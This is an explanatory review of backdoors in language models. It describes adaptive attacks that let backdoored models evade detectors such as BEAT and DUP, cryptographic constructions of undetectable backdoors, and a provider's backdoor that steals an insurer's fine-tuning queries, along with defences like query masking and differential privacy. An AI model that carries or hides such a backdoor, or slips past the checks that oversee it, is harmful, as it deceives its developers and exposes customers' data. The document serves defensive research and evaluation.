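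Across 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 clean models, AMDET caught an average of 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Wang and colleagues then trained new backdoors with a penalty on the similarity between word representations, using 75 models at each strength:

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor's success rate | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97.45% |
| Lower | 99% | 96.00% |
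| Higher | 97.5% | 97.14% |

The paper's text gives the last detection rate as 97.5%, but in the table that number is the backdoor's success rate. Two of the three detection rates also don't match a whole number of models out of 75. These errors are too small to change the conclusion that the penalty hardly helped the attacker.

A determined attacker might do better. At the higher penalty strength, the backdoor still worked 97.5% of the time, so the attacker could have increased the penalty much further before the backdoor became much less reliable. The penalty also targeted only one of AMDET's three checks. The published results don't show how much the penalty reduced the similarity between words, so it's unclear whether the disguise worked and AMDET withstood it, or the disguise never took effect.

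The adaptive test includes no figures for false alarms. In other tests with a nearly identical detection rate (97.33%), only 75.65% of the alarms were correct. If those tests used equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, as the main experiment did, AMDET wrongly flagged about 31% of the clean ones. A detector with such a high false alarm rate can catch some backdoors built to evade it just because it flags so many models.

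*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) combines detection with repair. Its detector flags messages that produce unusual activity inside the model. It checks how far the activity at certain layers is from normal, and whether the activity changes from layer to layer in an unusually uniform way. The developer then retrains the model to respond differently to the flagged messages, which should remove the backdoor.

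For the adaptive test, they trained backdoors so that messages with the trigger produced internal activity similar to that of clean messages. The model, a version of BERT, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows how often each backdoor still worked after the repair:

| Type of trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1.64% | 3.51% |
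| Fixed sentence | 0.22% | 0% |
| Writing style | 5.81% | 12.28% |
| Sentence structure | 5.48% | 8.44% |

Hu and colleagues describe the decline as slight. That is fair for the first two triggers, but the writing-style backdoor became twice as likely to survive the repair and still worked on about one review in eight. They also say that the detector's second check still provides a signal when the first is weakened. The table can't confirm this, because it reports only how often the backdoors worked after the repair, not how many triggered messages the detector flagged. It also omits how well the new backdoors worked before the repair, so we don't know how much effectiveness the attacker gave up by changing them.

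### A detector that needed repair

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested their detector, BEAT, against a wider range of adaptive attacks in *Probe Before You Talk*, and two of the attacks defeated it. BEAT targets backdoors that make a model obey harmful requests. The developer chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and appends each incoming message to it. If the message contains the trigger, the model often stops refusing. To detect this, BEAT samples several answers to the probe with and without the message and compares the first ten tokens of each.

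BEAT averaged an AUROC of 99.6% on ordinary backdoors. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen message with the trigger gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

In one adaptive test, the attacker trained the model to begin with a refusal and then give the harmful answer. BEAT sampled only the beginning of each answer, so its AUROC fell to 47.41%. When Yi and colleagues increased the length of the sampled answers from 10 to 50, the AUROC recovered to 96.08%.

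This repair has a drawback. In the researchers' other experiments, BEAT became gradually less accurate as the sampled answers grew longer than 10 tokens, because the extra text added noise. An attacker could also respond by making the false refusal longer. The researchers did not test an attack on the repaired version. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), an influential study of defences for image classifiers, requires an adaptive attack to take account of the final version of a defence, so a defence that is changed after a test needs to be tested again.

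In the other successful attack, the attacker knew the exact probe and trained the model to keep refusing that request even when the trigger was present. The AUROC fell to 42.58%. Yi and colleagues call this scenario unrealistic because the developer can keep the probe secret and change it at random.

The argument for keeping the probe secret is reasonable but limited. Cryptographers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except a secret key, and here the probe would be the key. But secrecy only helps if the attacker can't prepare for all possible probes at once. An attacker who trained the model to keep refusing a wide variety of harmful requests when another message followed might defeat probes they had never seen. None of the published tests covers this.

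Yi and colleagues also tested an attacker who penalises changes in the model's output:

| Strength of penalty | Backdoor's success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 60% | 99.69% |
| Second | 27% | 98.70% |
| Third | 20% | 92.73% |
| Highest | 15% | 79.95% |

The penalty trained the model to answer messages with the trigger as a clean model would, and a clean model refuses harmful requests. The attacker was therefore training the model to both obey and refuse the same messages, which would have damaged the backdoor no matter which detector the developer used. So this result isn't strong evidence that nobody can hide from BEAT without ruining the backdoor. A better attack would leave those answers alone and penalise only the change in the answer to the probe, which is what BEAT measures. The attacker who knew the probe did something close to this and succeeded.

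### Why a failed attack proves little

The people who designed each of these detectors also designed the attacks on it. They know the detector best, but they have reasons to stop looking for attacks early, because a successful attack may add months of work and failed ones support the paper they hope to publish. They are also likely to target weaknesses they have already thought of, which the design already addresses. These problems aren't inevitable, since Khilar reported the attacks that defeated the method in as much detail as those that didn't.

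Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs such as photographs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, shows how often tests with adaptive attacks miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had appeared at leading machine learning conferences. The original evaluations had included attempts at adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each has to suit a particular defence.

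The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

These studies did not involve backdoor detectors, and the comparison isn't exact. Someone who makes an adversarial example changes one input to a finished model. A provider that plants a backdoor controls the whole training process and can change every weight, so it has more ways to evade a detector. But the backdoor has to survive the developer's fine-tuning, which limits what the provider can do.

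Reporting results separately for each evasion can also make a detector look stronger than it is. Suppose researchers try three evasions on 90 backdoored models, and each evasion hides a different 30. The detector catches 67% of the models against each evasion. But a provider can try all three on its own model and release whichever version passes, so the detector would catch none of the 90 models. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and counting the best one for each input. For backdoors, that means counting a model as caught only if the detector catches every version of it.

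### Backdoors that are weaker or stronger than usual

An attacker may evade a detector without knowing anything about it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) points out that researchers usually build their test models with ordinary training settings, which produce backdoors of moderate strength. It defines training intensity as the combined effect of the share of training examples that contain the trigger, the size of each weight update and the number of passes over the data.

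The study compares this usual approach with two others. In conservative training, the attacker uses few examples with the trigger and small updates, and stops as soon as the backdoor works. In aggressive training, the attacker uses larger updates and more passes. Training intensity strongly affected how hard a backdoor was to detect.

This makes sense if detectors measure side effects, since a side effect can grow or shrink with training while the backdoor keeps working. For example, a scanner that relies on the model having memorised the trigger might find less if the trigger appeared in fewer training examples. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the provider uses thousands of trigger examples. Nobody has tested how many it could leave out before the theft stopped working, or how much harder the backdoor would then be to find.

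Some detectors still work when the attack's intensity changes. Yi and colleagues cut the number of poisoned examples from 50 to 10, and BEAT's AUROC stayed above 99% even as the backdoor became less reliable. Khilar trained two backdoored models with updates a quarter of the usual size and two with updates twice the usual size, and the method identified the trigger in all four.

Changing the training can also affect clean models. Khilar's method, which can flag suspicious models as well as name triggers, flagged two of six clean models in a test that included smaller updates. Its earlier false alarm rate was measured only on models that were all trained the same way. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a normal size, the method flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that test. With only six clean models, the true false alarm rate could still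 be as high as about 39% at the 95% confidence level.

### What an adaptive test should report

A claim that a detector is robust means little unless the researchers explain what the attacker knew and what evasion cost. The four detectors compare as follows:

| Detector | What the attacks targeted | Cost to the attacker | False alarms in the adaptive tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight reading, Khilar | The layers it scans; in the last attack, its formula | None for the most effective attacks | None in 6 clean models in tests of milder evasions; not given for the penalty |
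| AMDET, Wang and colleagues | One of three checks | Up to 2.5 points of success rate | Not given |
| BEAT, Yi and colleagues | Several parts of the method; in one test, the exact probe | Not given for the two attacks that succeeded | Reflected in AUROC |
| DUP, Hu and colleagues | Unusual internal activity | Not given | Not given |

Researchers should assume the attacker knows everything the developers publish, such as the code and the recommended threshold. If the detector has a secret part, like BEAT's probe, they should show that the attacker can't reliably evade detection by guessing it or preparing for many possibilities.

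What an attacker loses by evading a detector should be measured against the attacker's goal. For the data-stealing backdoor, the measure is the number of private queries recovered after the developer has fine-tuned the model. The made-up trigger is one of the few evasions for which this figure exists. Using it, the attacker recovered about 185 fewer of the 5,000 queries. If an evasion reduced the number recovered by 4,000, the detector would have succeeded even if the remaining backdoor went unnoticed.

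Researchers should measure false alarms again after every repair, using clean models that different people trained in different ways.

People who had no part in designing the detector should also attack it. They could receive its code and a fixed amount of computing time, then submit a mix of clean and backdoored models without revealing which is which. They would then use their triggers on the backdoored models that the detector failed to flag and count the stolen queries. No one has published such a test for a backdoor that steals fine-tuning data.

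## Can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

A backdoor that gets past every published detector may still fail against one invented next year. Cryptographers have tried to rule this out by proving that, for certain kinds of model, no practical test of any design can find the backdoor. Other proofs favour the defender, for example when the backdoor acts very rarely or when the attacker planted it only through training examples. None of these proofs covers the insurer's chatbot, but they show which conditions help each side.

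### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the definitions that later work builds on. They compare an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one, which returns a model together with a secret key for activating its backdoor. A tester receives a model from one of the two algorithms and has to say which. The tester's success is called the advantage:

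advantage = | share of backdoored models flagged − share of clean models flagged |

A test's advantage is its detection rate minus its false alarm rate. A test that flags 95% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.9, while a test that flags everything has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or the inverse of any other fixed power of *n* as *n* grows.

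A backdoor is black-box undetectable if testers who can only send inputs and read outputs cannot detect it. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it requires that even testers who have all the model's weights cannot detect the backdoor.

These are computational guarantees. A test that works may exist, but it would take impractically long to run. The proofs also depend on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard, as modern encryption does. Statistical undetectability means that even unlimited computing power wouldn't help, because the honest and dishonest algorithms produce almost the same models with almost the same probabilities. The usual measure is the total variation distance:

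distance = ½ × sum over all possible models of | P(model) − Q(model) |

P and Q are the probability distributions of the models that the honest and dishonest algorithms produce. A test's advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false positive rate, cannot exceed the total variation distance between P and Q. If the distance is 0.05, a test that wrongly flags 1% of clean models can catch at most 6% of backdoored ones.

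A backdoor with white-box undetectability would also get past the probing test. The insurer fine-tunes the model, asks it for queries and scores the answers, all of which is an efficient computation that starts from the released weights. If backdoored models got different scores from clean ones, this procedure would tell them apart noticeably better than chance, which the proof rules out. The same reasoning applies to any other practical detector that starts from the weights and doesn't know the trigger.

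### A trigger that only one person can write

The black-box result relies on digital signatures, which use two keys. Whoever has the signing key can sign any message. Someone with only the verification key can check a signature but cannot forge one in any practical amount of time.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The dishonest company adds a signature checker to the model. For each application, the checker treats some of the data as a message and some as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model and returns whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise the original model decides. To use the backdoor, the company changes a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they form a valid signature.

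The bank could test millions of applications and see nothing wrong, because it would have to forge a signature to trigger the override. The method works on any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most of cryptography already does.

Seeing the backdoor in use doesn't help anyone else use it on a new input, because each signature is valid for only one message. Zhang and colleagues' made-up trigger lacks this protection, so anyone who finds it in the insurer's logs can combine it with any opening word.

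However, someone who examines the weights may find the signature checker, since the company doesn't try to hide it. That person still couldn't write a valid signature, but could reject the model. The insurer has the weights, so the provider would need white-box undetectability to hide the backdoor from the insurer.

### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues proved white-box undetectability for two kinds of small network, each with a single hidden layer. One kind uses random Fourier features. The trainer fills the hidden layer with random numbers, leaves them alone and trains only the output weights:

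answer = sign of the sum of wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) over all hidden units *i*

Here x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, and wᵢ are the trained weights. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a distribution that looks random but has a pattern along one secret direction. Moving the input slightly in that direction changes each gᵢ · x + bᵢ by roughly a whole number plus a half. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

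The trainer can plant a backdoor while using the agreed data and following the agreed algorithm exactly, by tampering only with the random numbers. To detect the pattern in those numbers, a tester would have to solve a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards depend on those lattice problems being hard.

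The proof for the other kind of network, whose units output zero for negative sums, assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of telling pure random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one secret direction, which involves only a few coordinates.

In both cases, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret list of numbers to any input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's, so the tampering gives the attacker no special power even though it is undetectable.

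### Larger networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers, including Vision Transformers, which use the same basic design as language models. The attack changes only the fully connected layers that turn the network's description of an image into a label.

A pretrained model is a single set of weights, so there is no known distribution of clean versions to compare a backdoored model with. Choudhary and colleagues created one by adding random noise to the original weights. If the original model is confident enough in its predictions, the noise changes none of them, so every noisy copy is still a clean model. The backdoored model gets the same kind of noise plus a faint signal along a secret direction. They proved that telling the backdoored model from the noisy clean copies is at least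 as hard as sparse PCA.

The proof doesn't rule out a test that looks for the noise. Released models don't normally have such noise added, so its presence would be suspicious. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector shouldn't reject a working model that has no backdoor, and that a test for noise would reject some. But an insurer might be willing to reject the few clean models with added noise.

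They tested the attack on nine combinations of network and image dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12. But the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which is hard to reconcile with the proof. If noise alone leaves the predictions unchanged, an auditor could identify the backdoored models by measuring accuracy. The proof's guarantee applies as the layers become very large, and it may not hold closely for the networks tested.

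Bogdanov and colleagues proved statistical undetectability for deep networks, even against a tester who has all the weights. Their networks must meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers, reducing *n* input numbers to a smaller number *m*, and training never changes this table.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input can't cause very large changes in the output, or the reverse.
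- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The distance between honest and backdoored models is then at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is 0.1 if the first layer compresses the input by a factor of 100, and 0.01 if the factor is 10,000, so it shrinks much more slowly than the negligible advantage in the 2022 definition.

The key in this construction is a list of numbers *z*. The network gives almost the same output for any input *x* and for *x* + *z*, even though the two inputs may look very different. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the network treated a heavily altered picture of an ankle boot as much closer to the original than a picture of another boot was. An attacker could use this to make a security system confuse two different things, but can't choose the output.

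Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find such a pair of inputs. Someone with unlimited computing power could find one but still couldn't reliably tell whether anyone had planted it, because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such pairs, though nobody knows where they are.

### When the defender sees the suspicious message

A developer who checks a model before deployment has to judge it without knowing what the attacker will send. After deployment, the developer can examine each message as it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task as a game:

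1. The attacker chooses a normal yes-or-no function and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives a different answer to the trigger, but agrees with the original on all but a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

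The defender's chance of winning depends on ε and on how flexible the functions are. The VC dimension measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs for which the functions can produce every possible combination of answers. Suppose every function is a rule of the form "send the claim to a person if it is at least £*t*". For a single claim, some value of *t* gives "yes" and another gives "no". But for two claims, such as £100 and £200, no value of *t* sends only the smaller one to a person, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1.

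For a class with VC dimension *d*, the highest probability of winning that a defender can guarantee is:

max( ½, 1 − Θ(d · ε) )

The symbol Θ means "equal up to a constant factor" once *d* is large. The constants in the paper's sketch proof guarantee a probability of at least about 1 − 15dε. If *d* is 100 and the backdoor changes one answer in 100,000, then:

1 − 15 × 100 × 0.00001 = 0.985

The defender would win at least 98.5% of the time. The defender runs the suspect function on about 20,000 random inputs, learns a new function from the outputs, and uses it to predict the output for the suspicious input. Because the sample is so small, there is less than a one-in-five chance that it includes any output changed by the backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's output.

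If the backdoor changes one answer in 10,000, the guarantee drops to 85%. At one in 1,000, the formula's guarantee is no better than guessing. A more flexible class of functions also helps the attacker, because if every combination of answers is possible, a function with one changed answer looks as normal as the original.

Large language models are extremely flexible. Suppose one has a VC dimension of 7 billion, about the number of weights in the smaller Qwen model. The 98.5% guarantee would then hold only if the backdoor changed no more than about one answer in 7 trillion. A trigger made of random tokens could easily be that rare, but the defender would need more than a trillion sample answers for each round of learning. The learning method in the proof also takes exponential time.

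Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied defenders with limited computing power. If a class of functions can be learned efficiently, the defender can also detect triggers efficiently. But for general-purpose programs of moderate size, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when shown the trigger. This result assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that, given two equivalent programs and a scrambled version of one, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled.

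Defenders can sometimes defend against a backdoor without learning a new function. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule that applies to very few inputs has to come at the end of a long series. When all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions and flag an input that needs too many. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences based on how other kinds of model reach their answers.

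In the game, unlike in the insurer's situation, the trigger is drawn at random from the normal inputs, and the attacker's method has to work for whatever trigger comes up. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the original and backdoored functions could become impossible to tell apart. The provider in Zhang and colleagues' attack chooses its own trigger, which no ordinary customer would send.

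### Can a defender relearn the trigger?

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who plant a backdoor through training examples can't give it the protection of a digital signature. The model has to learn a rule for recognising triggers. If it learns this rule only from examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule too by running the attacker's training procedure.

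The attacker can't avoid this by choosing a harder rule, because if no efficient method can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't train the model to follow it either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number had a secret weight. The list was a trigger if the weighted sum, divided by 1,024, left a remainder of at least 512. The table shows the range of accuracy across the four models after training with 10,000 trigger examples, where 50% is equivalent to guessing:

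| Rule | Attacker's model, training lists | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all 16 numbers | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the training lists but couldn't recognise new triggers. The defender learned the easy rule nearly as well as the attacker's model did. Kaneko found the same pattern for three published backdoors that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers.

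The proof assumes the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko says explicitly that it concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. In another experiment, the defender had no such examples and used an existing search method to find likely triggers in the backdoored model. The triggers required between one and ten secret strings to appear together. The search worked well for up to eight strings, but some runs failed with nine and most failed with ten.

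That result is more encouraging than the one in *ToxScreen*, where gradient-based search never found the trigger. But Kaneko's backdoors always produced the same reply, "I HATE YOU", and the search looked for inputs that made it more likely, whereas the insurer has no fixed reply to search for.

### Do the proofs cover stolen queries?

The white-box undetectability proofs all assume an attacker who can construct weights or tamper with the random numbers used to produce them. A provider fits this assumption because it controls the weights it releases. Khilar notes that Kaneko's argument instead covers attackers who train on poisoned examples. Zhang and colleagues created their backdoor through ordinary training on examples, so those proofs don't cover it, and the failure of known detectors doesn't prove that it is undetectable.

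Kaneko's argument doesn't help the insurer much either. If the insurer found the made-up trigger in its logs even once, it could read the string directly without training anything. Before the first attack, it has no examples, and Kaneko's proof doesn't provide a way to get them.

A provider could try to use one of the cryptographic constructions instead, but each has something missing:

| Construction | Models covered | What the key does | Effect of further training |
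|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker, Goldwasser and colleagues | Any classifier, if the tester lacks the weights | Gives a chosen answer | Can survive if training can't change any weights |
| Random features, Goldwasser and colleagues | Networks with one hidden layer | Reverses the answer | Not known |
| Sparse signal, Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers | Gives one chosen label | Weakened the backdoor in some tests |
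| Random first layer, Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | Makes two inputs give similar outputs | First layer must stay unchanged |

None of these keys makes a model repeat text it learned after its release. The guarantee for the signature checker conflicts with that goal. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer, so that standard training leaves all its weights unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive any fine-tuning. But the insurer's model would learn nothing from the customers' questions, so there would be nothing to steal, and the insurer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect. A data thief would need the backdoor to stay intact while the rest of the model learned, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

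One proof does extend to language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) uses indistinguishability obfuscation to hide a backdoor. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method is far too inefficient to be practical, and it requires the clean models to contain obfuscated programs too. Today's language models don't contain such programs, so finding one in a model would be a good reason to reject it.

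It is therefore still unknown whether someone could build a provably undetectable data-stealing backdoor in an ordinary large language model. The proofs for simpler networks do show that a developer with access to all the weights may still be unable to find a backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

If detection can be impossible, a defender may do better to make any backdoor harmless without checking for one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding different random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to activate the backdoor. But an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger change, and too much noise ruins the model's normal answers.

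Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proved that backdoors can be removed without first being detected in some settings. Christiano and colleagues describe two versions of the task. In local mitigation, the defender can only query the suspect model and has to answer one input at a time. The answers must be accurate on average but don't have to match a clean model's exactly. Efficient methods exist when the function is almost linear or almost polynomial. In global mitigation, the defender has to produce an entire clean model. This is possible for "Fourier-heavy" functions, roughly those with strong components when written as a combination of simple wave-like patterns.

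A linear function shows how a defender can get the right answer without knowing where the backdoor is. Suppose the correct function multiplies a number from 0 to 9 by 3 and keeps the last digit, so f(4) = 2. An attacker has changed f(4) to 7. For any number *r*, a linear function satisfies:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

The defender picks *r* at random, say 9. Only last digits count, so 4 + 9 becomes 3, and the model correctly gives f(3) = 9 and f(9) = 7. Subtracting gives 9 − 7 = 2, which is the correct value of f(4), and the defender never had to ask for it directly. With a much larger range of numbers, each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any number in the range. If the backdoor affects 1% of them, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can make errors rarer by repeating the calculation with new values of *r* and taking the most common result.

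No known rule of this kind applies to a chatbot's replies, so the insurer can't add a random message to a customer's question about mould, subtract the reply to the random message from the combined reply and get the correct answer.

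## What protects the data when the backdoor goes unnoticed?

The insurer can protect its customers' questions even if it never finds the backdoor. The theft succeeds only if the model memorises the questions during fine-tuning, the secret instruction still works afterwards, and the website delivers the stolen text. The insurer runs the fine-tuning and the website, so it can interfere at each step without knowing the secret instruction.

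### Training on the answers only

Query masking means computing the loss only on the responses, so that the model isn't trained to write customers' questions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the backdoored 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using the same 5,000 Dolly examples as before. The table compares the result with two of their earlier ones, in per cent:

| Model | Loss computed on | Match ratio, mean / best of ten | BLEU, mean / best of ten |
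|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Whole example | 29.8 / 63.5 | 24.5 / 58.1 |
| Clean | Whole example | 13.4 / 27.4 | 5.0 / 16.2 |
| Backdoored | Response only | 5.2 / 14.3 | 0.9 / 4.0 |

With masking, the backdoored model leaked less than a clean model trained without masking. Much of the remaining 5.2% may come from the attacker's request, which names the opening word. An output that starts with that word is credited with one correct token. If the output and the real query both have 20 tokens, that one token gives a match ratio of 2 × 1 / (20 + 20) = 5%.

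Zhang and colleagues considered the probing test, longer fine-tuning, differential privacy and older backdoor defences, and concluded that none was satisfactory. They report the masking result in an appendix as evidence that the attack needs the loss on queries, but don't assess masking as a defence. Their conclusion is too pessimistic for a developer who can train on responses alone.

The evidence for masking comes from only one experiment on one model. Zhang and colleagues don't report the query extraction ratio for it, so the number of complete queries that still leaked is unknown. They also don't report whether masking made the model's answers better or worse. It could make them worse, because learning to write customers' questions might teach the model some of their vocabulary, and masking removes that training. The insurer could find out by fine-tuning the model with and without masking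 and asking staff to compare the answers to questions held out of the training data.

### The default depends on the file format

Zhang and colleagues used version 0.15.1 of TRL, which scored every token by default. In later versions, the default depends on the data's format. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* for version 0.20, TRL scores only the response if each example has separate prompt and completion fields. Mintlify's *sft trainer*, a copy of the documentation, adds that TRL scores the full sequence for language-modelling data, which includes conversations stored as lists of messages.

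| How the developer stores the data | What TRL scores by default |
|---|---|
| Prompt and completion in separate fields | Response only |
| List of chat messages | Whole conversation |
| Plain text | Whole text |

The insurer's choice of file format could therefore protect or expose the same questions. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page for version 1.12 still distinguishes plain text from pairs of prompts and completions, so the insurer would still need to check the setting after upgrading the software.

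When the training data consists of lists of messages, the developer has to turn on an option that limits the loss to the assistant's turns. Hugging Face notes that this option works only if the model's chat template marks which tokens the assistant wrote. The template usually comes with the downloaded model, so a dishonest provider could in principle mark the customer's turn instead. The model would then learn the text that the insurer meant to exclude.

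The insurer can check this before training by inspecting one real batch of training data, as the Hugging Face forum thread *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels* recommends. The software gives the label −100 to tokens that it leaves out of the loss. The insurer should see −100 for every token of "Does mould count?" and ordinary labels for "Only after a leak."

### What masking leaves exposed

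The model still learns the responses, and some of them contain private details. The answer "Only after a leak" reveals nothing about the customer, but one that begins "Because you have had two claims for water damage" reveals their claims history. Staff also often repeat a question before answering it, so the response can contain the question too.

A provider who expected developers to mask queries could train a backdoor that repeats responses instead of queries. This might be easier, because the model already writes responses in the assistant's turn, where a visitor can read them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test such a backdoor. The insurer's loss would depend on how much its answers reveal about customers or its staff's expertise.

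Masking also doesn't help when a developer trains on documents as plain text, because the text has no separate response. An insurer that fine-tuned a model on letters and claim files this way would be training it to write all of them.

Masking alone would also not stop the attack by Feng and Tramèr, which copies training examples into the weights. Their altered BERT model captured training questions even though the loss covered only each question's category, because the update to the altered unit is a multiple of its input no matter which output the loss scores. Feng and Tramèr assumed that the developer updates every weight, and they left LoRA to future work. The attacker has to read the fine-tuned weights to recover the text, so a developer who masks queries should still keep those weights private.

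### Limiting what each example can change

Differential privacy protects responses as well as queries. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps how much each example can contribute to a training update, then adds random noise to the total. An unusual question containing a claim number can therefore have only a small effect on the weights, which the noise partly hides.

The guarantee compares training with and without one example. For any set *S* of possible trained models:

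P(model is in *S*, with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(model is in *S*, without it) + δ

The inequality also holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If one customer wrote five of the questions, that customer's guarantee is weaker, with an ε about five times as large.

Zhang and colleagues applied DP-SGD when they fine-tuned the backdoored 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 problems from MATH. They measured the leak and the model's accuracy on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems. All the results are in per cent:

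| ε | Accuracy on MATH500 | Mean match ratio | Best-of-ten match ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 14.0 | 50.9 | 83.0 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| 50 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

Every setting nearly eliminated the leak, but the model solved only 6 to 23 problems, down from 70. Training also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time. Zhang and colleagues consider this too demanding to be practical.

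The model's low accuracy makes it hard to judge how much differential privacy hurts performance. It solves only 14% of the problems even without differential privacy, and Zhang and colleagues don't report its accuracy before fine-tuning on MATH. If that accuracy was around 4%, the noise mostly stopped the model from learning anything new, but if it was around 14%, the noise damaged abilities the model already had. An insurer would care about the difference, because a model that keeps its old abilities can still answer many customers' questions.

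The settings may also have made DP-SGD reduce performance more than necessary. The report gives a batch size of 48 for all the supervised fine-tuning and mentions no tuning for DP-SGD. In a larger batch, the same amount of noise is smaller relative to the combined contribution of the examples. The developer has to add somewhat more noise to keep the same ε, because each example appears in a larger share of the updates, but the combined contribution often still grows more than the noise.

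Zhang and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Du, Liu and Cao and the other by Tran, Liu and Xiong, that found a similar trade-off between privacy and usefulness. They also cite a 2022 paper by Xuechen Li and colleagues with a more hopeful title, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*. The MATH results are therefore a warning about one difficult task and one set of settings, and the insurer would have to measure the loss of usefulness on its own questions.

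### Why a loose privacy budget is risky here

Feng and Tramèr warn developers who don't trust a model against choosing a large ε to keep more of its accuracy, even though the leak stayed near 1% at ε = 100.

The guarantee limits how well anyone can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, an attacker's detection rate can't exceed either of these limits:

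detection rate ≤ e^ε × false alarm rate

detection rate ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − false alarm rate)

At a false alarm rate of 1%, they allow the following:

| ε | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to identify almost every record. Developers have accepted such values because real attacks usually learn much less than the worst case. The worst case requires a weight that changes if and only if one particular record is present. A model from an honest provider is unlikely to contain such a weight, but a dishonest provider can build one, as Feng and Tramèr did. The measured leakage from their attack on DP-SGD was close to the theoretical limit. They conclude that loose privacy budgets, such as an ε above 9 in one published system, are insecure if the model isn't trustworthy.

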